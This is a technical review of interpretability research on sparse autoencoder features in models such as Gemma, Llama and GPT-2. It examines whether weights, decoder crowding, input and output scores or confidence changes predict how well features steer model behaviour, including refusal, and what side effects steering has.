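A researcher can calculate part of a feature's effect without running the model, by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to get a score for each token. Liu and Deng used this calculation to look for features with an obvious target in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They called a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its scores fell mostly on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B favours "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models qualified, averaged over the layers. In Llama, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. These shares depend on the cutoffs, and other reasonable cutoffs gave 10% to 50% for the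 Gemma models.

Liu and Deng then ablated up to 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they also ablated a non-semantic feature that was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of that feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the other feature changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

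This is good evidence that the weights can identify a token that a feature affects, but weaker evidence that they can identify the features with the largest effects. The test measured the effect on the token that the weights link most strongly to the semantic feature, and there was no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to affect that token. The size of an ablation also depends on the feature's activation, and the pairs matched only in vector length. The semantic feature's activation was probably much larger, because the test used the text on which that feature was most active. The semantic features also changed the whole next-token distribution more, which addresses the problem with the choice of token but not the difference in activation.

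A feature that favours no particular output token can still affect where a model attends, and a forecast that uses only the output matrix would miss this effect. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a "query" vector at the current token with their "key" vectors. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices, and found features that should strongly influence where a head attends. In at least 93% of pairs, ablating a feature with highly focused queries changed the head's attention more than ablating a comparison feature. About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama met this criterion.

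### Crowding and the coefficient a feature needs

Decoder crowding is a less direct measurement because it compares a feature with the rest of the dictionary, not with the model. Khan and colleagues computed it both as the cosine similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour and as the average similarity over its 50 nearest neighbours, which they call neighbour density.

They expected crowded features to be easier to steer. Steering along one direction also pushes the residual stream along similar ones, so if the neighbouring features also promote refusal, a smaller coefficient might be enough.

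This argument has a gap, because crowding can't by itself make a feature easier to steer. The vector that enters the model is the same whatever else the dictionary contains. If someone deleted all of a feature's neighbours from the dictionary, the feature would no longer be crowded, but steering with it would have exactly the same effect. Crowding can only be a sign of something else about the direction, for instance that it lies in a part of the space that the model uses for refusal.

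To test whether neighbour density is a useful sign, Khan and colleagues took the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text. They then dropped any that barely changed the model's output in a trial intervention, which left between 75 and 300 features per setup. For each remaining feature, they generated answers at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 and recorded α*, the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and α*. A negative value means that features with denser neighbourhoods tended to need a smaller coefficient.

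| Model, layer and depth | Features that reached the threshold | ρ among those features | ρ among all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 (77%), 16,384 features | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 (77%), 65,536 features | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 (85%) | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 (92%) | 54 of 100 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
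| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 (48%) | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 (86%) | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 (47%) | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 (72%) | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 (50%) | 98 of 113 | about 0.01 | +0.275 |

The association is stronger than chance in most of the Gemma setups. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the crowding scores, correlations rarely exceeded about 0.2. The AUROC for distinguishing features with α* ≤ 3 from the rest ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 and was highest on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20.

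Including the features that never reached the threshold weakened the correlation on Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 from −0.512 to −0.222 (last column of the table). If uncrowded features simply needed stronger steering, these features should have been among the least crowded, and including them should have strengthened the correlation. The crowding score ranked the features that responded, but it was much worse at predicting which features wouldn't respond at all, which is arguably more useful to know.

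Crowding also failed to predict the value of α*. In the four Gemma setups where most features responded, the cross-validated R² was between −0.005 and 0.068 (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B it was −0.698, much worse than guessing the average. The coarse grid may partly explain these low scores, since in one setup 87 of the 88 responsive features had an α* of 2, 3 or 5, which left little variation to predict. But the rank correlations come from the same grid, so the grid probably isn't the whole explanation.

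### Deep layers, other models and the measurement of refusal

The correlation nearly disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, and at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B nearly half the features had no effect large enough to count. Khan and colleagues conclude that the signal weakens near the output. But the trend is uneven. In Gemma-2-2B the correlation was stronger at 85% depth than at 77%, and in Llama it was about the same at 47% and 72%.

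Part of the failure at layer 24 may come from how they scaled the intervention. They report that the residual stream was about 2.5 times as long there as at layer 22, so the same coefficient α pushed 2.5 times as hard and the answers became incoherent. That could happen only if the code multiplied α by the length of the stream, and their formula doesn't include that step. With the formula as written, the same push would be weaker relative to a longer stream.

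On Qwen3-8B the sign reversed. The 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, so trying crowded features first, as the Gemma result suggested, would have favored these features. Among the other 98, crowding had no relationship with α*. Khan and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from the SAE's training method, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. They think this weakens the link between a feature's geometry and its function. However, their Llama SAE also used BatchTopK, and it showed a weak correlation with the expected sign. They also mention that the Qwen SAE's training filtered out some unusually large activations, which might matter more.

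The results are also uncertain because a program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". Checked against an independent judge on 160 answers, the program was right 97.9% of the time when it reported a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. Khan and colleagues argue that the true correlations are therefore probably stronger than the measured ones. This follows if the program missed refusals at random. But if crowded features tend to produce stock refusals and isolated features tend to produce softer ones without the stock phrases, the program would make isolated features look harder to steer with than they are, and the true correlation would be weaker than the measured one.

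Another result bears on why crowding sometimes predicts steering. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, Khan and colleagues averaged the decoder directions of the selected features to get a refusal direction. The neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as aligned with this direction as the neighbours of hard features, and this alignment predicted α* with ρ = −0.450. They take this as support for their argument about neighbours. But a feature that points towards refusal will usually have neighbours that do too, and its own alignment would be enough to explain why it is easy to steer. If so, measuring that alignment would be simpler than measuring crowding.

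It's also unclear how closely these features relate to refusal. In the same setup, 59 of the 75 features never activated on a set of 99 safety prompts, even though the prompts came from the pool used to select the features. The researchers also tried to measure whether features that activate together are easier to steer, but with so many inactive features they couldn't test this properly.

As a rough comparison, they also steered each feature once at α = 1 and used the change in refusals to predict α*. On the larger Gemma-2-2B dictionary, this gave ρ = −0.339, against −0.435 for neighbour density. With 89 features, the difference could easily be chance. The calculation on the weights did about as well as generating 100 answers per feature. However, steering at α = 1 was a weak trial because at least half the features needed α ≥ 3 to respond.

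### Forecasting side effects

A feature is of little use for steering if it also changes much else in the model's behavior. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict such side effects for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each intervention added the feature's decoder direction, with α = 1, at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage. Some passages strongly activated the feature, some activated it barely or not at all, and others were random.

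The first outcome was stability. Let Δℓ be the list of changes in the logits on one passage, and let m be the average of these lists over all passages. Then

stability = average of |cos(Δℓ, m)|

If a feature changed two logits by (1, 0) on one passage and by (0, 1) on another, m would be (0.5, 0.5) and the stability about 0.71. If the change were the same on both passages, the stability would be 1. Duan also used a signed version, which omits the absolute value and so gives a lower score when effects point in opposite directions.

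The second outcome was collateral spread. Duan used another SAE at a later layer and counted how many of its commonly active features changed by more than 0.05. Because a strong intervention will naturally disturb more features, there is also a version that divides by the size of the effect:

collateral per effect = (average number of later features disturbed) / (average length of Δℓ)

This definition of a side effect is broad. There was no target behaviour, so the count includes any later features through which the model produces an effect a user might want.

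Duan made the forecasts from four kinds of measurement:

- Geometry: the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and decoder crowding. Crowding here uses absolute cosine similarity, so a feature pointing in the opposite direction also counts as a neighbour.
- Activation statistics: how often a feature is active on ordinary text, how strongly, and how evenly its activity is spread.
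- Co-activation: which other features tend to be active at the same time.
- Direct effect on the logits: the result of applying the output matrix to the decoder direction, summarised by its length and by how far it concentrates on a few tokens.

Only the first and last kinds of predictor are computed from weights alone. The main set of predictors combined all four kinds but left out activation strength. Duan fitted a linear regression with these predictors, tested it by cross-validation, and compared it with regressions that used only activation frequency or only activation strength. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values on held-out features. The last two rows give the average improvement over eight outcomes.

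| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stability, from geometry | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Signed stability, from the main set | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Later features disturbed, from geometry | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Later features disturbed, from the main set | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Mean gain over activation frequency | +0.39 | +0.42 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
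| Mean gain over activation strength | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.39 |

These forecasts are moderately good, but some of their success might come from predicting how strong an intervention is, which is less interesting than predicting how clean it is. For example, decoder vectors in the Llama SAE differ in length, and Duan added all of them at α = 1, so a longer vector meant a stronger intervention. Length predicted the size of the change in the logits, with ρ = 0.727. The other three SAEs have decoder vectors of equal length, so they don't have this particular problem.

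To control for strength, Duan removed the part of each stability score that effect size, coefficient and natural activation could explain, and tried to predict the remainder. The main set still predicted signed stability with correlations of 0.56 on GPT-2, 0.49 on Pythia and 0.37 on Llama, but only 0.24 on Gemma. The correlation for absolute stability on Gemma was about zero. Duan didn't apply the same control to the collateral counts. On Llama, the forecast correlated less well with collateral per effect (0.47) than with the raw count (0.63), which suggests that effect size accounted for part of the correlation with the raw count.

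### Using the forecast to choose features

Duan also tested whether the forecasts help someone pick features. A regression trained on some of the features predicted how cleanly the others would steer, as measured by a score that combined high stability with low collateral per effect. Duan then steered on new passages with the features that had the best and worst predicted scores, 25 to 32 in each group. The groups had similar predicted effect sizes. The selection used geometry alone for GPT-2 and the main set for the other models.

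| Model | Stability, predicted clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, predicted clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 (p < 0.001) | 3.49 vs 4.01 (p = 0.020) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 (p < 0.001) | 0.682 vs 0.707 (p = 0.62) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (p = 0.13) | 0.433 vs 0.450 (p = 0.002) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32K dictionary | 0.220 vs 0.212 (p = 0.28) | 0.209 vs 0.281 (p < 0.001) |
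| Llama-3.1-8B, 128K dictionary | 0.260 vs 0.222 (p = 0.08) | 0.248 vs 0.293 (p = 0.09) |

The forecast helped with both stability and collateral effects only on GPT-2, and the collateral result there is fragile. It doesn't remain significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons, and it disappeared when Duan doubled the coefficient to 2. The Pythia result is strong for stability, but the clean features also had larger effects, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. The Llama result with the smaller dictionary is the best evidence that the forecast helps reduce collateral effects, since it remains significant after correction and the groups had almost identical effect sizes.

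These comparisons also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the realistic alternative is to choose features at random, not to choose those with the worst scores. On Gemma, random features had a collateral per effect of 0.434, almost the same as the 0.433 for features predicted to be clean. The forecast could identify features to avoid there, but it didn't improve on a random choice. On GPT-2, the clean features were significantly more stable than random ones, but their lower collateral per effect could have been chance (p = 0.08). On Pythia, the clean features were clearly more stable than random ones.

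Stability was also low in absolute terms on the two larger models, at around 0.2, which means that the typical change on one passage was nearly at right angles to the average change. Hoang and colleagues similarly found that few features in Gemma-2-2B shift the logits in one consistent direction. A researcher who chooses the most stable features from such a dictionary will still get unstable ones.

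The best single predictor varied from model to model. For the number of later features disturbed, it was decoder crowding on GPT-2 (ρ = 0.466) and the length of the direct effect on the logits on Pythia (0.391) and Llama (0.464). On Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder vector and signed stability (0.350). Duan therefore concludes that the procedure transferred across models but no particular predictor did. A regression on measurements that take little compute beat the simple baselines in all four models, but the finding from GPT-2 that crowded features disturb more later features can't be relied on elsewhere.

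The forecasts therefore require steering data from the new model as well as the autoencoder's weights. To fit the regression, someone has to steer with a few hundred features in that model and measure what happens. Forecasting the effects of the remaining features then takes little work, so the method could still save a lot of effort with a dictionary of 32,000 features.

A new dictionary for the same model may also need a new regression. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE four times as large, keeping everything else the same. The gain over activation frequency hardly changed (+0.42), and the gain over activation strength fell from +0.39 to +0.27. But selection with the main set, which had improved collateral but not stability with the smaller dictionary, no longer significantly improved either. Selection by direct logit effects alone improved only stability.

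Liu and Deng describe one way dictionary size could matter. A large SAE may split a smaller SAE's single feature into several features with similar directions, each contributing only part of the original vector. Crowding would then rise and each feature's effect might shrink, even though the language model hadn't changed.

### Are crowded features messier or just stronger?

In the experiments of Khan and colleagues on Gemma and Llama, crowded features usually needed smaller coefficients. In Duan's experiment on GPT-2, crowded features disturbed more of the later features. Both findings would follow if crowded features had a larger effect per unit of coefficient, though neither study tested this. The findings therefore don't establish that features that need smaller coefficients have worse side effects.

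Suppose feature A has twice the effect of feature B on refusal and on every later feature. If B needs α = 4 to raise refusals by 10 points, A needs only α = 2. At α = 1, A moves each later feature twice as far as B does, so more of them pass the 0.05 threshold and A appears to have more side effects. But if a researcher steers each feature just enough to raise refusals by those 10 points, A and B will disturb the later features equally, so there would be no reason to avoid A.

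Dividing by effect size is meant to correct for this. The GPT-2 groups had similar effect sizes (3.52 and 3.80) but differed in collateral per effect, which suggests that strength doesn't explain the whole difference. However, Duan selected those groups using several geometric measurements, so the difference might not be due to crowding. The division also doesn't remove the influence of strength. When Duan doubled α from 0.5 to 1 for the clean GPT-2 features, their collateral per effect rose from 0.76 to 1.71. Any feature looks messier when steered harder, because only changes above a fixed threshold are counted.

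Results from the two models that appear in both studies give the idea little support. On Gemma-2-2B, crowding predicted α* fairly well at layers 20 and 22, but Duan found that it predicted the number of disturbed features poorly at layer 12, with a cross-validated correlation of 0.17. On Llama-3.1-8B, crowding predicted α* only weakly, and the best single predictors of the number of disturbed features were the length of the decoder vector and the length of its direct effect on the logits. These results don't clearly contradict the idea either, because the studies used different layers and Khan and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the models. Khan and colleagues plan to measure side effects both at a shared coefficient and at each feature's own α*, which would test the idea. If crowded features had more side effects only at the shared coefficient, their strength would explain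 the difference.

### Changing the geometry on purpose

All of these correlations come from dictionaries as their makers trained them, in which crowded features may differ from isolated ones in many other ways. A better test of whether crowding causes anything is to change it and see what happens. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did something close to this by training SAEs with a penalty on overlapping decoder directions:

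loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of squared dot products between pairs of decoder directions)

A larger λ forces the directions closer to right angles. The motivation is a theorem about a simplified linear model, which puts an upper limit on the error in the output after an intervention. When a researcher changes feature j by δ, the part of the limit that depends on the intervention is proportional to

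δ² × Σ cos²(feature j, feature k), summed over all other features k

Fifty neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.2 would add 50 × 0.04 = 2 to this sum. At a similarity of 0.1, they would add 0.5. Since the theorem gives only an upper limit, it shows that low crowding keeps interference small in such a model, but not that high crowding makes it large.

Miller and colleagues trained four SAEs with λ between 0 and 0.0001 for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They then fine-tuned the language model with each SAE left in place, so that all information had to pass through the SAE. The earlier objection that a feature's neighbours can't affect steering doesn't apply here, because the SAE has become part of the model.

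In each SAE they found 12 features that corresponded to men's first names. They took 30 arithmetic word problems, put in each of the 12 names, and replaced the active name feature with each of the 11 others, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same.

The side effects followed a less regular pattern. The share of the original answer's wording that survived the swap, in the same order, was 0.763 without the penalty and 0.773 with the strongest penalty, but 0.746 and 0.730 with the two intermediate ones. Compared with no penalty, the set of active SAE features also changed slightly less after the swap with the strongest penalty and more with the intermediate ones. If overlap between features were the main cause of side effects, they should have declined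 steadily as λ rose.

The improvement might also come from something other than geometry, because each penalty produced a different SAE and a different fine-tuned model. There was only one SAE for each penalty, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. The task was also a lenient test, since changing the name in a word problem doesn't change the correct answer.

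Less crowding made the name swaps more successful, whereas Khan and colleagues found that more crowding made refusal easier to produce. These results may not conflict, because the interventions were quite different. Miller and colleagues used a fixed, large coefficient of 200, so they didn't measure which features could be steered with the smallest coefficient. The neighbours' effects might also matter. A refusal feature may have neighbours that also promote refusal, whereas the neighbours of "Mike" may well include other names that compete with it. If so, researchers can't use a crowding score to predict whether an intervention will succeed unless they also know what the neighbouring features do.

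## Does a feature that detects a concept also control it?

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates it. If a feature is active whenever a text mentions yoga, they call it the yoga feature, and they may expect that steering with it will make the model write about yoga. If this worked reliably, they could use the label to predict the effect of steering beforehand without extra work, since many published dictionaries already include labels.

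*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that researchers find useful for predicting a behaviour differ from those useful for steering it. The paper credits the term to a 2024 paper by Wattenberg and Viégas. The discrepancy can arise because a feature can be associated with a behaviour without causing it, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

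Bhalla and colleagues tested detection and control on ten simple topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on sentences with and without each topic, and every probe classified new sentences with 100% accuracy. They then used the probes' weights to steer the models as they continued open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", and checked whether the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens.

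They divided the size of each edit by the length of the original activation to compare methods whose coefficients have different scales. The probes had perfect accuracy but needed much larger edits than a method based on the logit lens, which converts the activation into a score for every token, raises the score of "yoga", and converts the scores back into an activation. Difference-of-means vectors and SAE features also needed larger edits than the logit lens method. When steered too strongly in one example, the model repeated "yoga" with the logit lens method and "the one and only" with the probe.

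The probes' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe can succeed by recognising that the topic has already come up, while steering has to make the model bring it up next. Bhalla and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation when they compared the directions. Directions from probes, difference-of-means vectors and SAE features were somewhat similar to one another, but the SAE directions were nearly at right angles to those from the logit lens. They speculate that the logit lens directions mostly represent the token the model is about to produce, and the others mostly represent tokens it has already read.

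The comparison favours the logit lens, though, because this method raises the score of exactly the word that the test counts. The researchers couldn't apply it at all to a broader concept, writing in French. The edit size for SAEs also includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which is there before anyone changes a feature. The experiment shows that a feature can detect a concept perfectly but control it only weakly. It doesn't show that the logit lens controls concepts better in general. Prompting the model to discuss the topic usually worked better than any of the edits.

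### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues proposed separate scores for the two roles a feature can play. Both start from a list L of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction. To get the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and pick out the token in each sentence on which it is most active. Then

input score = (number of these tokens that appear in L) / (number of these tokens)

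If 37 of 45 tokens were in L, the score would be 0.82. A high score means the feature responds to the same words that its decoder direction favours.

The output score measures whether the feature makes the model produce those words. The researchers run the model on "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They find the token in L that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and calculate

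P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it.

Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and the intervention moves the highest-ranked token in L from rank 2,000 and probability 0.0001 to rank 1 and probability 0.8. Then P rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.8, so the output score is about 0.8. The rank hardly matters with such a large vocabulary, so the score is close to the token's probability after the intervention. On a neutral prompt, P is usually negligible without the intervention, so Arad and colleagues can compute the score from a single altered forward pass.

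Computing the output score requires a forward pass with the intervention applied, because the logit lens ignores the later layers. The score is therefore a brief trial of the intervention, not a static property of the feature. It took about six seconds per feature on one GPU, whereas the input score takes almost no time if the feature's activations are already saved.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and few features scored highly on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

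Two examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is nearly zero. Moderate steering with it produced a sentence about a teacher, and strong steering produced "school" repeatedly. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

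To test the output score as a diagnostic, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many tokens from L appeared in each. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from depth, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 without filtering. But filtering also helped among late-layer features, so the score adds information beyond a feature's layer.

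This test is somewhat circular because the output score measures whether an intervention promotes the tokens in L on one prompt, and the test counts the same tokens on other prompts. It would be more surprising if the score predicted a language model's ratings of whether the steered text expresses the concept, and AxBench provides that test.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

AxBench pairs each concept with an SAE feature. Wu and colleagues also replaced that feature with the one that had the highest AUROC for detecting the concept in labelled text. The table gives steering scores (out of 2) for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

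| Method | Reported by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature paired with the concept | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | Wu and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Difference of means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| SAE feature, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
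| SAE feature, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE feature, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The first two rows give the most direct evidence on whether detection predicts control. Choosing a feature for its ability to detect the concept barely changed the steering score. This doesn't support the idea that features that detect a concept better also steer it better, though it would be only weak evidence against that idea if the two procedures often chose the same feature.

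In Arad and colleagues' experiments, features filtered by output score scored 86% higher than unfiltered ones at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Their own unfiltered features scored much higher than those, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the scores from the language model that graded the answers are unstable.

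Filtering also excludes a concept from the average when its feature has a low output score, whereas the averages for the other methods cover all the concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier, such as those with an obvious word attached, and prompting or ReFT-r1 might also do better on them. So the table doesn't show that filtered SAE features nearly match ReFT-r1 at layer 20 or beat it at layer 31. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can use the filter to tell that a feature is unlikely to work, but may not find a replacement.

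### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a related question about whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity (about 50 to 820 features active at once).

Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and having it write a short description. The model then used the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. The score was the share it got right, averaged over 100 features per SAE. This measure is fairly coarse because ten of the 14 passages were random. If the feature was inactive on all ten, the model could score 71% with a useless description by predicting no activation on any passage. Wang and colleagues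 measured steering with AxBench's grading method.

They compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's τ. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable SAE also steers better. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

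The relationship varied with the SAEs' sparsity. τ was 0.54 among those with about 50 active features and −0.22 among those with about 520, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance. When SAEs were grouped by sparsity, the average τ across groups was 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall association may therefore exist because sparser SAEs are both easier to interpret and better for steering.

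These are also correlations between averages for whole dictionaries. One dictionary could have more interpretable features and better steering than another, even if the interpretable features within each steer worst. The study therefore helps with choosing an SAE, but choosing a feature within an SAE requires comparing the features within it.

### Selecting features by a change in confidence

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to choose features, which they call Δ Token Confidence. They run the model once normally and once with a feature amplified, both times on "From my experience,". Their general formula averages over the k most probable next tokens, but they used k = 1, for which it becomes

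ΔC = −log p_after − (−log p_before)

where each p is the probability of whichever token is most likely in that run. If the top probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC would be −log 0.8 + log 0.2 ≈ −1.39. They choose features with a large ΔC in either direction, because either an increase or a decrease in certainty shows that the feature affects the output.

Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on which tokens the model predicts. A feature can score highly by making the model certain of a word unrelated to the feature's label. It can also have a large effect and score zero, for example if the top token changes from "I" with probability 0.3 to "hair" with probability 0.3.

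The selected features nevertheless steered better on average:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. They may have averaged the percentage improvements for individual SAEs, which would give more weight to SAEs with low scores.

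The procedure also gives Δ Token Confidence an advantage. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of features with large changes in confidence, steered with each, and kept the best-performing set. Some sets contained only a few features, so their average scores would vary a lot by chance, and the best of several would look good even if the selector were useless. They gave the output score a set of the same size, but that size had already worked well for Δ Token Confidence. A fairer test would choose the set using some concepts or prompts and report the score on others. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a brief trial helps, but weak evidence about which of the two trials is better.

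They then found that τ was −0.069 after selection, with a confidence interval that included zero, and concluded that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the best features. This doesn't follow, because the first τ compared interpretability with an SAE's steering score, while the second compared it with the percentage by which selection improved that score. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% while the other's is 150%. The result suggests that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection. Testing whether interpretability still predicts steering among the selected features would require correlating it with those features' steering scores.

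### Features that control without detecting

A feature can also fail to detect a concept even though its decoder direction matches that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small artificial network whose concepts were known in advance. The network compressed 32 inputs into 8 numbers and learned to represent 22 of the inputs well. Bal trained SAEs on those 8 numbers and matched each known concept to the feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, a common threshold for saying that an SAE has found a concept. For two of them, however, the matched feature never activated in 500 samples that contained the concept, despite a cosine similarity above 0.999.

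Steering with these features works very well, so Bal's name for them, "causally inert", is misleading. This is possible because the network saved space by representing some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of the same direction. Suppose concept A is (1, 0) and concept B is (−1, 0), and the SAE learns one feature for both, with decoder direction (1, 0) and activation max(0, h₁). The feature's activation is 1 for A and 0 for B, so it can't detect B, and ablating it does nothing when B is present. But adding −1 times the decoder direction produces B exactly. In Bal's experiment, steering the two features with the right sign changed the intended output 310 and 203 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

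The abstract's figure of up to 77% of matched features being inert comes from an earlier run with a deliberately poor SAE, in which the matched feature never activated for 17 of the 22 concepts. However, Bal identifies only one of those 17 as reaching the 0.90 threshold. In a later run under stricter controls, 3 of the 18 concepts that reached the threshold had inert matches, and in the well-trained SAE it was 2 of 22.

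Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cartography. Each concept's direction came from the difference between 8 prompts about the concept and 8 prompts about something else. Only seven concepts had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, which is far too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models. One of those seven features never activated on its concept. Many of the matches may not have been specific to the concept, since a single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

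The refusal features that Khan and colleagues used may also control a concept without detecting it. In one setup, nearly all of them increased refusals, although most never activated on safety-related prompts. Discarding features that failed to detect the concept would have removed most of these. Equally, a feature's success in steering refusal wouldn't justify using it to monitor for harmful requests.

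### When detection and control go together

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, followed both detection and control through a model's training. They took checkpoints (saved copies) of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one for dialogue. At each checkpoint, they used pairs of short scenarios to find directions for six emotions, steered the model with them, and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the answers expressed the emotion.

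Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger when prompted before then. The researchers conclude that a model can represent a concept well before anyone can steer it. But expressing anger when prompted doesn't show that a linear direction can detect anger, which is the detection that matters for a diagnostic.

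Their own measurements suggest that linear detection and control developed together. When they projected activations for new scenarios onto the anger direction, the results looked like noise before 48% of training, and the values in the higher layers were above 0.8 after 68%. Since many things improve during training, this timing alone doesn't show that one ability depends on the other. The comparison between emotions is a little more informative. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, and the directions for emotions that became steerable earlier also tended to change abruptly at earlier checkpoints. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only six emotions.

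A self-driving model provides a clearer positive case. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that plans a car's path from a single camera image, the car's past motion and its intended route. They edited images while keeping the motion and route the same, so any change in a feature had to come from the image. Some features responded systematically to the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. Steering individual features changed the planned path's sideways displacement, curvature and braking, and these changes rose or fell steadily with the steering coefficient. They report that the steering effects were consistent with what the image edits and an analysis of which features were active together had suggested.

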